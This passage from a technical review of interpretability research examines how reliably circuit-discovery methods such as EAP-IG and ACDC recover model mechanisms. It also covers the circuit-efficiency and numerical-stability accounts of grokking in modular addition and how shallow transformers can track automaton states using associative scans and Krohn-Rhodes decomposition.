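The circuit containing both copies passes this test. Removing one component of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is present, but lowers the score from 4 to 0 once C₂ is removed. A circuit that is minimal in this sense may not be the smallest, since C₁ alone is half the size and equally faithful.

Every head in the IOI circuit had a minimality score of at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. The evidence for completeness was weaker. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads had low incompleteness scores, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. The model can therefore use components that the circuit leaves out.

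*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses simpler definitions to study a transformer that finds formulas to fit numerical data. It calls a circuit complete if the model performs poorly without it, and minimal if removing any single component lowers performance by a set amount. These tests take far fewer runs, but no circuit can pass them all in the example with two copies. C₁ is not complete because the model still works without it, and the two copies together are not minimal because removing any single component doesn't lower performance.

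### What replaces the removed parts

All of these scores depend on whether researchers replace the excluded components' outputs with zeros, with average values or with values from another prompt (resampling). Suppose an excluded head always outputs a value between 4 and 6, and a component in the circuit subtracts 5 from it. The result is normally between −1 and 1. Replacing the head's output with its average of 5 gives 0, while replacing it with zero gives −5, a value the rest of the circuit never normally receives. Resampling keeps the result in the normal range, but the head's output then comes from a different prompt.

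The effect on scores can be large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a test of whether models choose correctly between "is" and "are". The circuits kept about 90 per cent or more of their models' accuracy on average with resampling, but with zeros their accuracy was between 33 and 51 per cent, no better than guessing between the two words.

A replacement can also make a circuit score higher than the full model. van Breda and Acar recommend using average values as replacements and measuring accuracy. With those settings, their circuit for producing a logarithm ranked the correct token first in 66 per cent of test cases, compared with 31 per cent for the full model. Such a circuit can do the task, but it doesn't closely match the model's behaviour.

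### Models with known circuits

Researchers can test a discovery method by running it on a model whose circuit is known. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a written program into a transformer, so researchers know in advance which steps the network carries out. InterpBench provides partly synthetic transformers with specified circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025 by Mueller and colleagues, standardises comparisons between methods for locating circuits and causal variables. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a version of EAP-IG, the gradient method described in the previous section, has the best average performance on this benchmark.

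A discovered circuit can match a model's behaviour without being the model's known circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran EAP-IG 30 times on one InterpBench model, setting the circuit size to 587 edges to match the known circuit. The runs produced 30 different circuits, which agreed with the model's answers 100 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99.93 per cent for the known circuit. The 30 circuits may share their most important edges, but this test provides no basis for choosing the known circuit over the others.

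### Higher scores for worse circuits

Geng and colleagues also asked whether faithfulness can rank two circuits of equal size in the wrong order. They started with published circuits for four language-model tasks and known circuits for ten InterpBench tasks. They created alternatives by replacing part of each circuit, from a single component up to 75 per cent of the circuit, with components outside it. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

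To measure behaviour separately, they used another 100 prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. (For Greater-Than, they counted valid answers instead.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on this second measure. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among the altered circuits for the four language-model tasks:

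| Task | Resampled values | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Predicting acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The second measure always used resampling, so the last two columns partly reflect disagreement between replacement methods. The first column is a fairer test of faithfulness. In that column, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was one percentage point, although the loss was at least five points for 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs. Each measure used 100 prompts, and the comparison included pairs however small the difference between their circuits, so some of the smallest misrankings may be noise.

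Misranking was more frequent among circuits found by discovery methods. With resampling, it affected 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the method. The average loss was 0.9 to 2 points. Scoring by differences in logits or probabilities instead of KL divergence gave similar overall rates.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacement values, which change the inputs to the remaining components. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs of circuits by restoring the model's original values on some of the excluded connections, without changing either circuit. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections where restoring the values corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

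They suggest that discovery methods should identify the supporting inputs a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those inputs belong in the circuit. They do not propose restoring values as a new way to score circuits, because the restored values may contain information that a circuit could not compute itself. Isolating a circuit without disturbing it remains an open problem.

### Several mechanisms for one task

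A faithful circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and "entity binding" problems. In entity binding, a model reads which box each object is in and must name the object in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98 per cent of its edges also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixture circuit's scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

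Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They created variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping 5 per cent of the model's edges, and tested it on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models:

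- in 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant;
- in 86 pairs, only one of them did;
- in seven pairs, neither did.

The seven pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. Still, some one-way failures were severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals reflect that task more than language models in general.

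Their remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, uses EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores and finds a separate circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, although Rai and colleagues told the program how many groups to form. In four of the seven, the new circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test further.

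### Several circuits for one mechanism

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between circuits as a difference in mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of tokens, then ten unrelated tokens, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The study ran the search algorithm ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

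The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. Most of the variation therefore occurred even within one type of input.

The circuits' functions differed much less. Edges that ACDC selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own condition. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Another test, which did not depend on the circuits, replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on another. The model then gave the second prompt's answer equally reliably whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

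The same procedure can detect real differences. Six small transformers each learned two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, and the first token determined which rule applied. Separate tests confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The circuits for the copying task, however, are only partial substitutes for one another. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common ones, but circuits found on common tokens reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. According to the paper, this is because the circuits for rarer tokens are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common tokens.

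These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who included a similar copying task and found that all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Together, the two papers show that the number of shared edges does not reliably indicate whether mechanisms differ. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 45 per cent, higher than that between the largest Pythia model's circuits.

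*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends testing each circuit on every condition before claiming that the mechanisms differ. It also recommends running at least three searches per condition and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Finally, it recommends scoring each circuit with only the selected edges active. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, keeping these extra edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

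*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs on logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every valid explanation of each one. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal values. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. A more thorough search would not have narrowed them to one, because the search was already exhaustive.

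### Circuit size as a measure of cost

If several circuits of different sizes pass the same test, we can't infer from the size of any one of them how much computation the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head IOI circuit with a simpler 13-head circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some redundant heads. The simpler circuit was about as faithful. It did worse on the random tests of completeness, but the search for the worst cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

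Search settings can change a circuit's size just as much. Van Breda and Acar's circuits for the logarithm had between 47 and 84 components, depending on the replacement values and the performance measure. For the copying task, moving ACDC's threshold by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three but had little effect on how well the circuits' edges transferred between conditions.

Even when a circuit is known, the number of edges depends on how they are counted. The InterpBench circuit has 30 edges in its original description, but Geng and colleagues counted 587. Their count is higher because the benchmark keeps all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, and they had to list every one to reproduce the circuit's computation exactly.

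The depth of a reported circuit can also depend on which paths the researcher includes. The longest path through the IOI circuit has four heads in a row, but the path through the duplicate token heads has only three, and the model uses both.

A circuit that passes a test gives an upper limit on the size needed to pass under those conditions; a smaller circuit might also pass. It gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the model uses. The circuit understates the model's computation if the model runs several redundant mechanisms at once and the circuit contains only one of them, and overstates it if the search kept edges that make no difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds direct evidence of unstable searches, but cannot establish whether the models also contain several independent mechanisms for copying.

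Comparing how much computation two learned circuits use requires the same kinds of components, replacement values, performance measure and threshold for both. Each search must also be repeated to show how much the circuit's size varies. If the difference in size between the two circuits is smaller than that variation, it is not evidence that one model computes less than the other.

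## Why does training replace memorisation with a general rule?

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The memorising circuit and the general one that replaces it both answer the training examples correctly, so training accuracy cannot explain the change.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. A network trained on half of the division table got almost all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The delay was longer with less training data. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, when training used about 25 to 30 per cent of the entries,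 each 1 per cent reduction in training data lengthened the median time to learn the remaining entries by 40 to 50 per cent.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer network, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units, on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the others right.

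The final circuit treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds their angles. A clock face with 12 positions, where each unit is 30 degrees, shows how it would compute 9 + 5:

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and becomes (0, −1). The number 5 is at 150 degrees and becomes (−0.87, 0.5).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the coordinates of 60 degrees, which is position 2.
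3. The last matrices give every possible answer a logit equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 2 gets 1, the answer 3 gets 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

The right answer has the highest logit, but only by 0.13. On a circle with 113 positions, the lead would be about 0.002. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes and adds up the logits. Suppose the clock has a second circle on which each unit is 150 degrees. The answer 3 gets −0.87 there, which cancels its 0.87 from the first circle. The right answer now totals 2, and the best wrong answers (0 and 4) total 1 each.

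The network for addition modulo 113 used five circles, on which a step of one unit is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues call the numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 its key frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total score of 5, and the answers one above and one below it each get about −2.

The evidence for this circuit is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one key frequency from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data. Whenever a network trained with weight decay generalised, it used a version of the same algorithm, with two to five frequencies. Other researchers have found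 networks that use a rival algorithm called "pizza", as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes.

### The circuit forms before accuracy improves

Knowing the key frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to follow both circuits through training. They removed those frequencies from the logits to see how well the network did by memory alone, and kept only those frequencies to see how well the new circuit did. Training had three phases:

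- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learns the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Its answers on the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies, and the parameter norm falls. Performance on new pairs stays poor.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised component disappears, the norm drops sharply, and the network begins to get new pairs right.

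The sudden improvement comes well after the general circuit has started to form. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorising circuit, whose output on new pairs is only noise and hides the general circuit's answer until cleanup removes the memorising circuit.

### The account based on circuit efficiency

Weight decay can produce a general rule even in a model with two weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. In about ten steps, gradient descent raises both weights equally, to about 0 and 2, which fits the example. But the formula is then 2x₂, so it gives 8 for 3 + 4. Any two weights that sum to 2 would fit the example equally well. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights close to the pair with the smallest norm, w₁ = w₂ = 1, which is ordinary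 addition.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply a similar idea to two competing circuits. They argue that grokking occurs under three conditions:

- one circuit memorises the training data, and another fits it with a rule that also works on new data;
- the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm;
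- the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

In a simple simulation by Varma and colleagues with all three conditions, the test loss (the loss on new data) fell late, as in grokking. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When both circuits were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

The quantity that training reduces has two parts:

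total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The constant α sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce the prediction loss because they make the network more confident. But larger logits usually need larger weights, which increase the weight decay term, so training settles where the two effects balance.

Suppose two circuits produce identical logits on the training data, but one has a norm of 20 and the other a norm of 30. Their prediction losses are equal, but their penalties are ½ × 20² × α = 200α and ½ × 30² × α = 450α. A network that uses the circuit with the larger norm can therefore reduce its total loss by shifting to the other, even if its training accuracy is already perfect.

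The arrangement with the lowest penalty may still include some memorisation. Suppose two circuits use separate weights, and each circuit's logits grow in proportion to its norm. If the more efficient circuit supplies 69 per cent of the logits and the other supplies 31 per cent, their norms are 13.8 and 9.3, and the combined penalty is about 138α, lower than for either circuit alone. Varma and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the best split depends on how quickly logits grow with the weights. If doubling all of a circuit's weights at least quadruples its logits, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit. If logits grow more slowly, every circuit contributes, and the more efficient ones contribute more.

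### The critical dataset size

The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. Let P_gen be the norm the generalising circuit needs to produce a given logit, and P_mem(D) the norm the memorising circuit needs to produce the same logit with D training examples.

If researchers add an example, the generalising circuit already gives the right answer, so P_gen stays the same. The memorising circuit has to store the new answer, so P_mem(D) rises with D. Memorising a handful of examples takes very little norm, and P_mem(D) starts out below P_gen. With enough examples it overtakes P_gen, and the crossing point is the critical dataset size:

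P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 20, while the memorising circuit needs 10 for 500 examples, 20 for 1,000 and 30 for 2,000. The critical size is then 1,000 examples. Weight decay favours memorisation below that size and the general rule above it. If the full table has too few entries, the memorising circuit's norm may never exceed the generalising circuit's.

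The constant α multiplies both circuits' penalties, so it does not affect which penalty is smaller. The theory therefore predicts that the strength of weight decay can change how long grokking takes but not the critical dataset size.

### Testing the theory

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers of the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues' network.

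They first measured how much norm each circuit needs. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which the angle-addition algorithm accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. As predicted, the norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size for memorisation but not for the general circuit. Results varied widely between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than some generalising ones. Random labels may also exaggerate the norm that memorisation needs, because in real addition a + b equals b + a, so a network can store one answer for both orders.

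The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The change was sharp, and it happened at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also found ungrokking on other tasks, and on most of them the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

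Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory because Varma and colleagues predicted it and it is hard to explain otherwise. The researchers only removed training examples, so new material could not have caused the network to forget, as it often does.

The third test was for semi-grokking, a late improvement that stops at middling accuracy. It could happen near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83 per cent accuracy on new pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the theory also allows training to settle on one circuit or the other.

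Many more runs stayed at middling accuracy only temporarily. One, with 1,532 examples, remained at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before its norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a more efficient version of the general circuit. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives this idea some support, finding that the circles for modular addition form in sequence, often two or three at a time.

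The critical dataset size depends on the model's starting weights and size. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept "oversimplified" because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that wider transformers generalise from less data.

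The prediction about the strength of weight decay concerns where training ends up, so some results that seem to contradict it may come from runs that stopped too early. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with about 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 in 27 per cent of runs with a weight decay of 0.01, 90 per cent with 0.1 and none with 1.0. The strength of weight decay greatly affects how quickly networks generalise. In one MLP in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a tenfold increase cut the average delay from about 220,000 steps to 25,000, although even stronger weight decay did worse. Very strong weight decay can also stop a network from fitting even its training data, in which case there aren't two successful circuits to compare.

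### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say that the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay, because grokking sometimes occurs without it. For example, Power and colleagues' network for division modulo 97 grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does.

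Later experiments confirm that weight decay helps but is not always needed. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, 20 per cent of runs generalised without it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five runs on addition modulo 31 generalised without weight decay in the time allowed, while every run with a weight decay of up to 0.003 succeeded. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting), but they got it with either weight decay or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

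Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors can prevent grokking. The softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. A wrong answer therefore stops affecting the sum once its logit is about 16 below that of the right answer. When this has happened to every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the example no longer strengthens the right answer.

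Networks reach this point because, once they have memorised the data, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up their weights. This makes the logits larger without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways:

- They replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly and avoids the rounding problem. An MLP trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax it had stayed at chance level.
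- They removed the part of each training update that only scales the existing weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100 per cent accuracy on new pairs within 400 steps, with no memorisation phase beforehand.

In the first experiment, the parameter norm rose substantially while the network learned to generalise, so grokking does not require a falling norm. Efficient circuits may still have had an advantage, because efficiency is the size of the logits relative to the norm, and logits can grow along with the norm. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Lyu and Li that, in certain networks, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing the right answer's lead over the other answers, relative to the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues mention the same work as a possible explanation for grokking without weight decay.

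The two accounts may therefore be compatible. Gradient descent might slowly favour efficient circuits, with rounding errors sometimes halting this process before it has a visible effect. Weight decay would then speed up the process and also keep the logits small enough for learning to continue. This combined explanation is still a conjecture. Prieto and colleagues' account does not by itself explain why a grokked network reverts to memorisation when training continues on fewer examples.

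Generalisation may also be less stable without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes an MLP that grokked without it and, after much more training, lost its accuracy on new data. With a little weight decay, accuracy stayed high.

### A smaller norm does not save computation

Training reduces the parameter norm of Nanda and colleagues' network, but a circuit that is efficient in this sense is no faster to run. The memorising and generalising circuits use the same single layer, and the network runs all of that layer for every question. At the position where the network gives its answer, the MLP's two matrices alone require 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 multiplications, and ordinary software performs all of them, however small the weights are. The network also has the same number of layers and units after grokking as before, so it should take just as long to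 answer.

It is also unclear whether the generalising circuit would need fewer operations if researchers could separate it from the rest of the network. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithm networks use to memorise, so no one can count its operations. In an ordinary computer program, memorisation could well be faster, as with the lookup table for parity, because the angle method must combine sines and cosines on several circles and then compare 113 possible answers. Weight decay favours the angle method because the same weights work for all 12,769 pairs, while a memorising circuit needs a larger norm for every pair it adds.

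## How can a few layers do the work of many sequential steps?

The network in the previous section needs only one layer to add two numbers. Other tasks, such as following a chess game from its list of moves or a variable through a program, take many steps, and each step seems to need the result of the one before. A transformer can read thousands of tokens but has far fewer layers, so it cannot give every step its own layer. It can still solve many of these tasks because it can often combine later steps with each other before it has computed the result of the earlier ones.

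### Tracking the state of an automaton

A finite automaton is an idealised machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, and a fixed rule gives its next state:

new state = rule(old state, symbol)

Liu and colleagues study the task of simulating an automaton, which means giving its state after each of T symbols. For example, a robot in a corridor of four squares reads the symbols "left" and "right", and stays where it is if a wall blocks its move. Its state is the square it is on. If it starts on square 1 and reads right, right, left, right, right, right, its states are 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Tracking the parity of a string of bits is another case, with two states.

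The direct method applies the rule T times in a row. A recurrent neural network (RNN) does this by reading one symbol at a time and carrying a vector from step to step. A transformer could do the same with T layers. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth becomes a negligible fraction of T as the sequence gets longer. They focus on shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of T, to exclude lookup tables of all possible sequences, which are also shallow.

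### The associative scan

Liu and colleagues construct a shallow circuit for every finite automaton. Its depth is of order log T, where T is the sequence length, so each doubling of the sequence adds only a fixed number of layers. The width of the attention layers is proportional to the number of states, and the width of the MLPs is proportional to the square of that number.

For each stretch of input, the construction stores a table that maps every possible starting state to the state it leads to. For example, "right, right" takes the robot from square 1 to square 3, and from squares 2, 3 and 4 to square 4. A layer can compute this table without the robot's starting position. Combining the tables for two neighbouring stretches gives the table for the longer stretch.

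Permutations, which rearrange a fixed set of objects, are a convenient example. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together, the swaps move the first cup to the end, whatever the starting order. Composing two permutations means replacing them with the single permutation that has the same effect.

Composition is associative, so a circuit can group the permutations in any way as long as it keeps their order. The order matters because applying the same two swaps in reverse order turns ABC into CAB.

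The table below shows a scan over eight permutations. An entry such as "3–6" means that the position holds the combined effect of the third through sixth permutations.

| Position | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5–6 | 3–6 | 1–6 |
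| 7 | 7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 1–7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7–8 | 5–8 | 1–8 |

In each layer of the scan, a position composes its own stretch of permutations with the stretch that ends just before it. With eight permutations, seven positions do this in the first layer, six in the second and four in the third, which makes 17 compositions at a depth of 3. Working from left to right takes only 7 compositions, but at a depth of 7. For 100 permutations, the scan takes 573 compositions in 7 layers, while working from left to right takes 99 compositions in 99 layers.

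The scan therefore buys its low depth with extra work. How much extra depends on the results the circuit has to deliver. A balanced tree, which Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) apply to this task in *Sequential Group Composition*, needs no more compositions than the step-by-step method, just as with parity, but it gives only the final product. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) uses a scan published by Blelloch in 1990 that gives every intermediate result with work of order T and a depth of order log T. For eight permutations, one can build the tree and then fill in the four missing results (1–3, 1–5, 1–6 and 1–7), some of them while the tree is still under construction:

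| Method | Depth | Compositions | Gives every intermediate result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Scan in the table above | 3 | 17 | Yes |
| Balanced tree | 3 | 7 | No |
| Tree with the gaps filled in | 4 | 11 | Yes |

### When a fixed number of layers is enough

For some automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the sequence. Parity is one example, because a single attention head can count all the ones at once. Tracking three cups is a less obvious example, because the order of the shuffles matters. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) outlines a method that reduces cup tracking to counting.

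Imagine the cups on the corners of a triangle. Every shuffle is a turn of the triangle by zero, one or two corners, sometimes followed by a flip. A flip reverses the direction of all later turns. A circuit can therefore proceed as follows:

1. For each shuffle, count the flips that came before it and determine whether the number is odd or even.
2. Add up all the turns, subtracting those that follow an odd number of flips, and keep the remainder after division by 3.

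This remainder and the parity of all the flips give the final order of the cups. Attention can do each count in one step, so a longer sequence doesn't need more layers.

Liu and colleagues extend this idea to all "solvable" automata. They use the 1965 Krohn-Rhodes theorem, which shows that an automaton can be broken down into simpler ones, much as a whole number can be factored into primes. For a solvable automaton, the parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that hold a value until the next reset. One transformer layer can simulate either kind, and the number of layers needed to connect them depends on the number of states but not on T.

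Using fewer layers requires more width. In the proof, the bound on MLP width includes the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the number of states, and a term proportional to T, as in the circuit that finds parity by counting. Particular automata can need much less width. For the robot in the corridor, Liu and colleagues give a two-layer construction that works for any number of squares, if the network can also take maxima. It finds the last time the robot was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

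If a shallow network does not exploit the structure of the task, the width it needs can also grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Marchetti and colleagues analysed two-layer MLPs that receive all the elements at once and must output their product. For a counter that wraps around after six, their exact solution needs 3,456 hidden units for sequences of eight elements and about 1.7 million for sequences of sixteen. Their 2,205 training runs with such counters were consistent with this growth, although narrower networks often found partial solutions. Deeper networks can avoid the exponential growth by composing two elements at a time. Marchetti and colleagues constructed weights that do this, but did not prove that training would find them.

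### Two complexity classes

The most familiar automaton that is not solvable tracks permutations of five objects. Whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers could simulate it for every T depends on an open problem about two classes of circuits:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. A gate may read any number of values at once and check whether most of them are on, which lets it count. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length.
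- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates that read at most two values each, if the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Researchers expect the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it. A single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision is in TC⁰. Barrington showed in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be recast as tracking permutations of five objects. If a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could track these permutations for sequences of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for every non-solvable automaton.

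This leaves open how many answers a shallow circuit could get right. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that fixed-depth circuits can reach on random inputs. It cites a 2013 result by Miles and Viola for A₅, the group of 60 permutations of five objects that need an even number of swaps. The ceiling for A₅ is no better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. That result must also assume that the two classes differ, since otherwise it would settle the open problem.

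These limits concern sequences of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how long a sequence a given number of layers can handle. In their construction, 32 layers are enough to decide whether an automaton accepts a sequence of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. They also remove some artificial features of Liu and colleagues' logarithmic-depth construction, which needs different weights for each sequence length and special position information, and leaves out residual connections. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths and repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. In their experiments, the depth transformers needed to learn hard cases grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, as the theory predicts.

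### Which algorithm do trained models use?

Training may not find a circuit even when one has been proved to exist. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including parity. Their best runs were as accurate on the other 18 as on parity, even for permutations of five objects, although more complex automata needed more layers. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they could not have memorised the answers. In the corridor task, some attention heads picked out the robot's contacts with the walls, as in the two-layer construction, but Liu and colleagues did not work out most of the circuits.

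Li and colleagues examined the circuits for permutations of three and five objects. Most of their models began as Pythia-160M, a small language model that had already learned from ordinary text. They trained it further to give the arrangement after each of 100 permutations. They considered four algorithms:

- **Step by step.** Each layer applies one more permutation. A model with 12 layers, such as Pythia-160M, would get only 12 steps into the sequence.
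- **Fully parallel.** A fixed number of layers finds the answer for any length, as in the method for three cups.
- **Scan.** Each layer doubles the length of the stretches that the model has combined.
- **Parity, then scan.** Early layers determine whether the final arrangement is an odd or an even number of swaps from the starting order. A scan then supplies the rest of the answer.

The parity of the final arrangement depends only on how many of the permutations are odd, so a model can find it by counting. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible arrangements, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

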